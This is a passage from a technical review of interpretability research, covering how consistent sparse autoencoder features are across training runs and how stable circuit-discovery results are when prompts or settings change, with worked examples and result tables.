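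Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3a + 4b and 5c. If two features can be active at once, the activation alone doesn't determine which description is right. If only one can be active, the ambiguity disappears, because no two of these directions lie on the same line.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its features that can cancel one another out. Here it is three, because 3a + 4b − 5c = 0. Suppose two different lists of strengths, each with at most k active features, produce the same activation. Subtracting one list from the other gives a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, no such combination exists, so the condition holds. In the example, a spark of three is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

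Song and colleagues then connect the condition to training. They assume that a TopK autoencoder reconstructs every training activation perfectly, and that every possible list of k strengths encodes some training activation.

1. Take any list of k strengths. By assumption, it is the encoding of some activation x.
2. Reconstruction is perfect, so decoding the list gives back x, and encoding x gives back the list.
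3. If two different lists decoded to the same activation, the encoder would have to return both lists for one input. It returns only one, so this is impossible.
4. The dictionary therefore meets the spark condition, and the uniqueness theorem applies to any two autoencoders trained this well on the same data.

These assumptions are very strong, since no finite training set contains every possible list of strengths. The theorem also compares only dictionaries of the same size with the same k. In the example of coloured shapes, six features with two active and nine features with one active can both reconstruct every shape exactly, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. A dictionary that mixed the two could break the spark condition. For example, if its "blue square" direction was the sum of its "blue" and "square" directions, then adding those two and subtracting "blue square" would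 give zero.

### From synthetic data to a language model

The synthetic test in which TopK autoencoders reached an MCC of 0.97 used a dictionary of exactly the right size. Agreement between runs rose along with recovery of the true features and ended at a similar level. Song and colleagues therefore use agreement as a substitute for accuracy on real models, where nobody knows the true features.

The substitute works less well when the dictionary is the wrong size:

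| | True features | Features in dictionary | Match with the truth | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much capacity | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too little capacity | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too much capacity, each run recovers the true features almost perfectly, but the runs still disagree. Song and colleagues explain that several learned features can match one true feature about equally well, so different runs learn different ones. The scoring probably adds to the gap, because recovery is scored on only the best 80 pairs, while agreement between runs is averaged over all 160 features. If half of the dictionary agreed at 0.95 and the surplus half averaged 0.59, the overall score would be 0.77. Someone who saw only the agreement score might reject a dictionary that had found nearly all the true features.

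Song and colleagues think that autoencoders for language models usually have too little capacity, because language contains far more concepts than any dictionary has features. In their simulations, a group of concepts that was twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many features. This leaves too few features for rare concepts, which makes the features that represent them less consistent.

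They found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on its activations, and the average agreement between runs was about 0.80. Agreement depended strongly on how often a feature was active:

| Times active per million tokens | Number of features | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
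| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest and most common groups together contain only 160 features, or about 1% of the total, so the typical feature is much closer to the middle of the range. But the rare features may matter most for safety, because a model may rarely do the things a safety team wants to detect. Song and colleagues list rare but potentially critical features among the unsolved problems.

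The average cosine of 0.80 is hard to compare with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported, which is the share of features that pass a test. Song and colleagues' data allow a rough conversion. Of 16,383 matched pairs, 13,640 had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed a threshold of 0.7. The share that would also pass the test on encoder directions may be much lower. The dictionary was also an eighth of the size of the one on Llama, and smaller dictionaries overlap more.

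For each type of autoencoder, Song and colleagues tried a range of settings and reported the one with the highest agreement across three runs. Chance probably didn't inflate the result much, since each score averages over thousands of features. But the result shows how much consistency researchers can achieve when they aim for it, and is weak evidence about the dictionaries that people already use. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined Song and colleagues' code and found that every run processed the training data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose also fixed the order, so neither study measured how much this source of randomness matters.

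The 30% figure comes from TopK autoencoders, the type that Song and colleagues recommend, although they attribute it to standard autoencoders. Switching to TopK is therefore not enough to make a dictionary consistent, and the two groups disagree about whether it helps at all.

### Do all uses need stable features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is only a useful way of dividing up activation space. If so, there may be no reason to expect two runs to divide it in the same way. Song and colleagues reply that high consistency has proved achievable, and that even a merely useful decomposition is more valuable to science when its parts are stable.

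The reply is right about the value of stability but doesn't show that the dictionary describes the model. A procedure can produce the same features every time because of how it was set up. Someone who accepts the pragmatic view can still want stability for practical reasons, such as reusing labels. But on that view, a feature's repeated appearance isn't enough to show that the model uses it. That requires separate evidence, for example from interventions on the model.

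A second worry is that strict standards would stifle exploration, because a researcher who wants ideas about what a model might be doing can learn a lot from a single dictionary. Song and colleagues agree that such work has value. They would apply the stricter standard to claims about causes, to safety checks and to claims that a set of features is the correct one. In these cases, they say researchers should define how much stability is enough and then verify it.

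This distinction is sensible because the consequences of a mistake differ so much. An exploratory researcher who follows up a feature from one unlucky run loses some time. A safety team that relies on one dictionary to declare a model free of some tendency may be wrong because another seed would have found the relevant feature. Even a high average score would give the team little reassurance, since it needs to know about a few specific features.

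Some critics also say that the field should focus on circuits and higher-level concepts rather than individual features. Song and colleagues answer that anything built on features inherits their instability. That is true of circuits made from sparse autoencoder features, but researchers can also study circuits made from a model's own components, which don't depend on a dictionary.

### Remedies and what they cost

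The most prominent attempt to make features more stable restricts the directions they can point in. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) noticed that an ordinary autoencoder can place a feature anywhere in activation space, including directions unrelated to the data. They required each feature to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Using every activation would take too much computation, so they summarised the data as 32,000 cluster centres and averaged those instead. A relaxed version lets each feature move a short distance away from the average.

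On DINOv2, an image model, features matched much more closely between runs, with an average matched cosine of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for ordinary TopK autoencoders. Reconstruction was almost as good, with 89.3% of the variance explained instead of 89.5%. However, coherence, which usually means the highest cosine between two features of the same dictionary, rose from 0.728 to 0.973. This suggests that some features were almost duplicates.

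However, Brzozowski and Chung noticed that every run used the same cluster centres and that each feature began as one of them, so two runs with different seeds started with identical dictionaries. To find out whether the restriction or the shared start produced the agreement, they trained ordinary TopK autoencoders from the same cluster centres. In the table, a lower distance means that two runs agree more closely, and R² is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains.

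| Autoencoder | Distance between runs, DINOv2 | Distance between runs, Pythia-160M | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start was enough on its own, and adding the restriction made agreement worse. In another experiment on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal autoencoders different random starts. After 50 million tokens of training, the average distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The experiments were small, covering one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, and they used default settings. Fel and colleagues found almost no loss of reconstruction in their larger experiments, so the loss may depend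 on the setup. But the comparison undermines the claim that the restriction itself makes independent runs agree.

Brzozowski and Chung use the result to separate stability from stabilisation. Stability means that two runs agree at the end of training. Stabilisation means that runs with different starting points move towards each other, which is evidence that the data favour a particular dictionary. Using the same seed twice gives perfect stability but no evidence of stabilisation. Shared seeds have caused confusion before. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, had started from the same seed. They think this probably explains why another group could match features between neighbouring layers.

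A team that wants to retrain an autoencoder and keep its old labels can start from the same cluster centres, which takes little compute and seems to work. But the resulting agreement between runs is very weak evidence that the features reflect the model.

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) gave the features a fixed order. During training, their autoencoder must reconstruct activations from only its first feature, from its first two, and so on, which pushes the most useful features to the front. They prove that if the spark condition holds and the true features differ in how often they occur, the best solution is unique, including the order of its features. On synthetic data with 100 true features, average agreement between runs rose from 0.57 with an ordinary autoencoder to 0.66 with theirs, and the match with the true features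 rose from 0.48 to 0.81.

The benefit was less clear on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. The early features were more stable than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, an existing design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, but the later features and the dictionary as a whole were less stable. The method also needs more computation, reconstructs activations slightly less well and is sensitive to design choices. On Pythia-70M, dictionaries trained on two different collections of text agreed closely when they started from the same seed, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the later features barely moved from their starting positions.

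A simpler approach is to penalise large weights in the autoencoder. Jedryszek and Crook added such a penalty to TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, the share of live features that passed the strict matching test in all their comparisons rose from under 2% to about 35%. The share of steering attempts that had the expected effect, as judged by a language model, rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

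In the configuration that Jedryszek and Crook used for steering, the penalty left only 1,699 of the dictionary's 16,384 features. The smaller dictionary doesn't fully explain the gain in consistency, because the number of consistent features also rose, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). The steering result is weaker than it looks, because they excluded features without a valid explanation. Of the 300 features they sampled from each autoencoder, all had a valid explanation without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. If the other 115 counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%. They suspect that the penalty works mainly by finding a better dictionary size. Training a small autoencoder without the penalty would test this, but they have not yet done so.

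Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a remedy that keeps the dictionary large. An ordinary autoencoder learns each feature's encoder and decoder directions separately, and the two can end up almost unrelated. Their method fixes the dot product of the two directions at 1. A single feature needs this value to reconstruct an activation perfectly, because when the activation is s times the decoder direction, the encoder must return s. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the change improved reconstruction and left almost no features permanently inactive. In a comparison on Gemma, it also made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training than ordinary training did. The method adds no settings to tune, and its drawbacks so far appear small, though on one benchmark ordinary training did slightly better when few features were active. Nobody has yet shown that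 it works on much larger models.

All of these methods are meant to make a single run more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled distinct features from many runs and obtained more stable autoencoders that explained as much variance as before. The benefit of pooling depends on the contribution of features that appear in only some runs.

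## Do the features that fail to reappear carry information?

Gerasimov and colleagues built their more stable autoencoders from the features in their pool that recurred most often. For comparison, they built a dictionary from the features that recurred least often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained less variance than an autoencoder given the same short training from random weights. Features that rarely recur therefore seem to contribute little to reconstruction, but they could still be informative as a group.

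### How often a feature comes back

The pool came from the 96 TopK autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues used to estimate each feature's probability of reappearing. They trained each autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, 64 of which were active at a time.

The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, with a match in nearly all the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in almost none. Some features were also much easier to find again than others in the nine runs that Paulo and Belrose compared on Pythia-160M.

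The split also depends on the model and the layer. With dictionaries of the same size, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10, and was between 0.5% and 4% in three layers of Gemma 2 2B. The highest unstable share was 47%, in Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 65,536 features. In this wider set of runs, GPT-2's layer 7 was 8% unstable and 45% stable, so the main experiment's figures of 10% and 52% are approximate.

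Too little training can explain some of the instability, but probably not all of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly.

### What the unstable features respond to

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Given the size of each group, about 38 of the 64 features active on a typical token are stable and about three are unstable.

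Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling more than meaning. Typical automatic descriptions of unstable features mention words that start with "Tro" or end in "-el", while those of stable features mention negations such as "no longer" or words related to peace and calm. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. After seeing 50 labelled examples from each group, GPT-5 sorted 88 of 100 new descriptions correctly without being told what the labels meant.

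To measure how much the features contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero and checked how much worse the reconstruction became. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers removed four for every stable one. On the averages above, four unstable features are active about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature (4 × 0.18% against 0.44%), so the comparison should, if anything, overstate the unstable features' contribution. Removing them still barely changed the explained variance, while removing a quarter as many stable features reduced it much more. The result was similar when the researchers put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

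### A shared subspace without shared features

An unstable feature may be missing from other dictionaries because it is noise, or because the other runs represent the same information with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for evidence of the second possibility by comparing whole groups of features:

1. Collect the unstable features of run A as the columns of a table X_A.
2. Find the r perpendicular directions that account for as much as possible of those columns' squared length. Let P_A be the projection onto the subspace that these directions span.
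3. Collect the unstable features of run B in the same way, and compute how much of their squared length lies inside A's subspace: ‖P_A X_B‖² / ‖X_B‖².
4. Compare this with the share for A's own features: ‖P_A X_A‖² / ‖X_A‖².

The two shares were close. Hardly any unstable features in one run have a counterpart in another, but the unstable features of both runs occupy nearly the same part of activation space. As further evidence, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise one run's unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on the features of a different run.

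However, the subspace is large, which weakens the evidence somewhat. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. The effective rank of a set of features, roughly the number of dimensions they use substantially, was about 500 for unstable features and 620 for an equally large set of stable ones. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of the squared length of an unrelated direction, so any two runs would overlap a good deal by chance. The classifier's success in a new run is harder to explain by chance overlap.

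### Why a plane has no unique dictionary

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could produce this pattern by creating artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, each with strength 1. TopK autoencoders trained on this data found the 80 unrelated features almost every time. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the subspace that the autoencoders learned for them overlapped between runs more than expected by chance.

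The spark condition explains why the plane causes trouble. With eight features active at a time, it requires that no set of 16 or fewer features can cancel out. The 80 unrelated features meet this requirement, because in 32 dimensions it generally takes 33 of them to cancel. In a plane, three features are always enough. Consider three directions of length 1, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

u₀ = (1, 0)
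u₆₀ = (0.5, 0.87)
u₁₂₀ = (−0.5, 0.87)

Adding u₀ and u₁₂₀ gives exactly u₆₀, so an activation made of u₀, u₁₂₀ and six features from outside the plane is identical to one made of u₆₀ and the same six. The first description uses eight features and the second uses seven. A TopK autoencoder with k = 8 allows both and does not penalize the longer one. Autoencoders trained from different seeds can therefore learn different directions in the plane and reconstruct the activations equally well.

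Even in the artificial data, this ambiguity is probably only part of the explanation. About a quarter of the directions in a plane (91 degrees out of 360) have a cosine of at least 0.7 with any given direction in it. If each run learned 20 features scattered at random across the plane, almost every one would have a match in any other run. A reappearance probability of 0.25 suggests that the learned features either cluster within the plane or point partly out of it.

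The true features were partly recoverable. The researchers selected activations for which the autoencoder used exactly one unstable feature, added that feature's contribution back to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the autoencoder's own directions were. But the procedure requires the number of true features, which nobody knows for a real model. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that unstable features in real models may have causes other than the one shown in the artificial data.

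### Concepts on curved surfaces

A model might place several features in a small subspace because the concept they represent varies continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours, temperatures and ages form other smooth shapes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities changed gradually too. This suggests that the model uses the shape and that it isn't just a by-product of how the data was plotted.

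An autoencoder can represent a curved shape with a few features that together span the space containing it, or with many features that each respond to one small region of it. Either way, more than one dictionary can be right. Suppose the days lie on a circle, and one dictionary has features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees while another has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point on the circle lies between two neighbouring features in both dictionaries, so each dictionary can reproduce it exactly with at most two active features. But the cosine between a feature from one dictionary and a feature from the other is always 0.5 or −1, so none of them match at the usual threshold. If the data is spread evenly around the circle, even a penalty on the total strength of the active features doesn't favour either dictionary.

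In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of spanning and tiling, which they call dilution. They trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of Llama and counted how many features it took to reconstruct each shape. The number was well above the dimension of the space containing the shape, because many features overlapped. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

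They argue that this explains why dictionaries differ between seeds, but their main experiments measure how features cover a shape, not how often they recur. Their examples also look quite different from the word fragments common among the unstable features in GPT-2. Spelling may have a similar geometry, but neither study shows this.

If the explanation is right, researchers should compare groups of features between runs, which requires a way to find those groups. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions of features were a poor guide to the groups. Looking at which features were active together and which excluded one another worked better, since features that span a shape tend to be active at the same time and features that tile it tend not to be. This method recovered groups for temperature and colour without labels.

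### The same test on an untrained model

Instability can also mean that the model has learned nothing for an autoencoder to find. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights and trained autoencoders on its activations as before. The share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds. Automatic descriptions of these features could still score highly, so someone who read only the descriptions might not have noticed that the model was untrained.

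Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found the same problem with descriptions in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of a similar size and trained TopK autoencoders on the activations. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and they scored the descriptions by how well they predicted where each feature would be active. For the largest model, the scores with random weights were about as good as those with trained weights, but the gap was clearer in the smallest models. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of its usual representation of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

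A network with random weights can produce features that are easy to describe because text has structure, such as recurring words, and random weights preserve much of it. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. They claim that a good average description score doesn't show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, but they don't rule out that autoencoders do.

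The unstable features of the trained GPT-2 also respond to narrow sets of tokens, so some of them may reflect the text more than anything the model learned. Repeating the subspace comparison on the random model would help settle this, because if the random model's unstable features also occupied a similar subspace in every run, a shared subspace would not be evidence of learned structure.

Even on trained models, an autoencoder can do well on standard tests without reproducible features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed every feature at a random direction and trained only the rest of the autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. Two such autoencoders with different seeds would have practically no features in common. On a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept, a frozen autoencoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Freezing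 the directions did worsen reconstruction, reducing the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison.

### Which autoencoders are more stable?

The choice of autoencoder greatly affects how many features are unstable, but researchers disagree about which type is best. Paulo and Belrose found that standard autoencoders, which use a penalty on total strength and are often called ReLU autoencoders, shared more features between seeds than TopK ones. This held even when both had similar numbers of active features. Song and colleagues found the opposite, with an average agreement of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 and 0.57 on Gemma 2 2B. The results from Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 favour ReLU:

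| Type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU is much more stable than TopK with about the same number of active features, but it reconstructs activations less well. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully account for the difference in stability. When ReLU has 91 active features and TopK has 32, they explain almost the same variance, but TopK still has about nine times as many unstable features. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features.

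The penalty on total strength may help because it distinguishes between descriptions that reconstruct an activation equally well. In the plane, describing an activation as u₆₀ takes a total strength of 1, while u₀ plus u₁₂₀ takes 2. Training therefore pushes a ReLU autoencoder toward u₆₀, whereas a TopK autoencoder can use either description. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly suggest that such penalties leave fewer solutions that are almost equally good. The penalty also shrinks every strength below the value that would reconstruct best, which would account for the lower explained variance.

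Dead features, which are never or almost never active, could explain much of the conflict. They receive little or no training, so they stay near their random starting directions and match poorly with features from another run. Song and colleagues report more of them in ReLU dictionaries than in TopK ones, and their score averages over all features, including dead ones. If half of a dictionary were dead and had an average match of 0.1, while the other half averaged 0.85, the overall score would be 0.475, almost exactly the ReLU result on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that revives dead features. Only 0.3% of the features in their ReLU dictionary were unstable, so it apparently had few dead ones left.

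Song and colleagues also chose the most consistent setting for each type, so they did not compare the types at equal sparsity. For TopK on Pythia, the chosen setting was 20 active features, the smallest number they tried, and both other studies found that TopK becomes more stable as fewer features are active. This can't be the full explanation, because on Gemma the best setting for TopK was 80. A fairer comparison would use the same model and the same number of active features, and score dead features separately.

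A newer study seems to favour ReLU but doesn't settle the question. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. The short and long runs shared 47% of their features for ReLU and 29% for BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK. However, in two of the paper's three example pairs of ReLU features, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights, so the percentages may be poor evidence of what happens when the seed changes.

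A more stable type of sparse autoencoder is also not necessarily more accurate. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types on artificial data with 3,200 equally common features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three. Yet the two types had almost identical stability on GPT-2, where nobody knows the true features.

### Does a weak average effect make a feature unimportant?

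When Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features, they measured the average effect over ordinary text, which can hide the effect of features that matter only occasionally. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the model's prediction error on that token by 1, a large change, the average error rises by only 0.00001. Removing four unstable features for every stable one doesn't solve this problem, because the test draws at random from about 1,600 unstable features, and one important feature would hardly affect the result.

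Rare features may also be unstable for a reason unrelated to shared planes. When Korznikov and colleagues made some of their artificial features much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder recovered almost none of the rare ones. TopK found 43% of the features overall and the other types found 7% to 9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. A rare feature can therefore be well defined and still be missing from most dictionaries.

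These two causes call for different responses. If a feature is one of many possible directions in a shared plane, training more autoencoders won't reveal the right one, and it makes more sense to study the plane as a whole. But if most runs simply miss a rare feature, the feature is real even if only one run finds it, and more seeds or more examples of the relevant text should help recover it. Reappearance probability is low in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

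There is also some evidence that directions with low stability are useful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the dictionary they had built from frequently recurring features, some of those features moved towards directions that recur less often. Training rewards better reconstruction, so these directions probably improved it. Paulo and Belrose found that some unmatched features were active more often than features shared by every run.

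A safety team that finds a worrying feature in only one dictionary therefore shouldn't dismiss it just because unstable features have little effect on average. The team can collect texts on which the feature is active, remove or strengthen the feature, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A low reappearance probability is a good reason to run this test before relying on the feature, but the team can't use it to predict the result.

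## When the circuit changes with the data, is the method or the mechanism unstable?

The instability of sparse autoencoders doesn't affect circuits made from a model's own components, but these circuits still often change when a researcher changes only the sample of prompts. Part of the cause is how researchers estimate the importance of each connection. The model may also contribute, since it can process prompts for the same task in different ways.

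### How researchers find a circuit

The usual example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They measured the model's preference by its logit difference, which is its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of them.

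To measure how much one connection contributes to this preference, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and store the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give one connection the value it had in step 2 and let everything after it recompute.
4. Subtract the first logit difference from the new one. The result is the connection's effect on this sentence.
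5. Repeat this for every connection and for many sentences, average each connection's effects, and keep the connections with the largest averages.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this procedure to trace the output back to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The main groups of heads detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the remaining name to the output.

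Most later studies automate the search. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and the exact method takes about two runs per connection and sentence, so 1,000 sentences would need some 65 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the result by multiplying the change in a connection's value by the slope of the output with respect to that value. This takes only three passes through the model per sentence for all the connections together. Because the slope can change between the two inputs, a refinement called EAP-IG averages it over several points between them.

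The estimand is a connection's average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind, μ = E[S(x, x′)], where S is the effect from step 4, x is the prompt and x′ is the prompt that supplies the replacement value. The estimator is the average over the prompts the researcher has, usually computed from approximate effects rather than exact ones.

### How much do scores and circuits vary?

Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) measured the variation at each stage. They first measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small on two tasks, IOI and completing a sentence with a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. If a connection's average effect is 0.10, effects of 0.05 and 0.15 are both ordinary. Approximation error can't explain this variation, because the effects are exact.

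With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues attribute this increase in relative variability to noise from the approximation. In their plots, however, EAP's standard deviations were generally smaller than the exact ones, and its means had shrunk even more. The approximation therefore seems to underestimate effects as well as add noise to them.

They then used EAP-IG to find whole circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. They added a third task, subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose a verb form that matches a noun. For bootstrap resampling, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared twice and others not at all. They measured faithfulness by circuit error, where lower values are better.

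| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Connections shared by two circuits of 100 | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 72 | 0.44 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.79 | 88 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 89 | 0.15 |

The third column converts the Jaccard index J into the number of connections, s, that two circuits of 100 connections share. Since J = s/(200 − s), s = 200J/(1 + J).

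The rows don't cover the same cases, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement task. On the five combinations of model and task that all three rows include, bootstrap resampling stands out even more, with an average overlap of 0.43 and a circuit error of 0.38. Fresh datasets and paraphrases look almost alike, with average overlaps of 0.75 and 0.80 and circuit errors of 0.16 and 0.15.

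Oddly, resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than collecting new ones did. In theory, a bootstrap sample varies around its source about as much as a fresh sample of the same size varies around the whole population. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than individual connections. The datasets may also have differed in size or content. On IOI, circuits for the base Llama model had an error of 0.66 under bootstrap resampling and 0.15 on fresh datasets, so the two experiments produced circuits of very different quality. The figure of 0.56 may partly reflect the particular datasets used for resampling.

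Changing the analysis settings could have a much larger effect. The most striking case was the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, where the overlap was only 0.09. This comparison changed both the source of the replacement values (an average or a contrasting prompt) and how the method combined each connection's scores (by sum or median). The circuits were also small, with 28 and 10 connections, and shared only three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all ten, the overlap would have been only 0.36.

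A third circuit in the same experiment shows that switching from a sum to a median mattered more than changing the source of the replacement values. When only the source changed, the resulting circuit had 16 connections and an overlap of 0.571, or 16/28, with the circuit of 28, so the larger circuit contained all 16. The circuit of ten shares only three connections with the larger one, and therefore at most three with these 16, so the switch to a median was enough to replace most of the circuit. A few prompts with very strong effects can make a sum large but have little effect on a median, so the two may measure different things about the same scores. All three circuits had nearly the same error, between 0.19 and 0.20.

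### What more data can remove

A connection's average score over n prompts can differ from the true average for two reasons. The approximation may have a systematic bias b, and the sample may happen to contain unusual prompts. If the real differences between prompts and the random part of the approximation error are unrelated, then

average score = μ + b + noise, where the variance of the noise = (σ²_prompts + σ²_approximation)/n

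Using more prompts reduces the noise but does not change b. The method keeps a connection only if its score passes the cut-off, so a small difference in score can determine whether the connection appears in the circuit.

Suppose a method keeps every connection whose average score exceeds 0.100, and connection A has a true average effect of 0.102. Its exact effects on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.051, half the mean. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.051/√100 = 0.0051, more than twice A's distance from the cut-off. The method keeps A in about 65% of samples, and two independent samples give different results for A 45% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.00051 and the method almost always keeps A.

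| Score used for A | Average | Standard deviation | Kept with 100 prompts | Kept with 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 0.102 | 0.051 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| Noisy approximation | 0.102 | 0.153 | 55% | 90% |
| Noisy approximation that is also too low | 0.095 | 0.153 | 37% | Under 0.1% |

In the last row, more data makes the circuit more stable but consistently wrong, because A belongs in the circuit and the method almost always leaves it out. Only a better approximation would help. Wu and colleagues tried to provide one by introducing conductance-based scoring, which weights each slope by how far the connection's value actually moves at that step, whereas EAP-IG weights every step equally.

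One borderline connection makes little difference by itself. If two circuits of 100 connections differ by one swapped connection, their overlap is 99/101, or 0.98. An overlap of 0.56 requires 28 such swaps, which means many connections must have had similar scores, or their scores must have changed a lot.

Exact ties are the extreme case, because the scores can't determine which of the tied components to select. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied transformers that predict the next step of a simple logical proof. They selected the ten highest-scoring attention heads from an ordinary model and from one trained so that 75% of its weights were zero. The two selections overlapped a lot under a fixed rule for choosing among tied heads, but much less when ties were broken at random, so the fixed rule had produced much of the agreement.

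The number of connections a method keeps can also largely determine how similar two circuits appear. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) analysed IOI in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04. But the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, with more than 2,000 circuits at each extreme, and a size difference that large is enough to keep the index near zero.

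Mahale also translated every circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, such as one saying whether the behaviour depends on early or late layers. Two circuits led to different statements 73% of the time, but only 27% of the time when they had the same size. Random circuits of matching size did so 42% of the time. Fixing the sample of prompts lowered the overall rate only from 73.2% to 73.1%, so for this model and task, collecting more prompts would have done almost nothing to make two analysts agree. Fixing the metric used to evaluate circuits lowered the rate to 59%.

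### When one average covers several mechanisms

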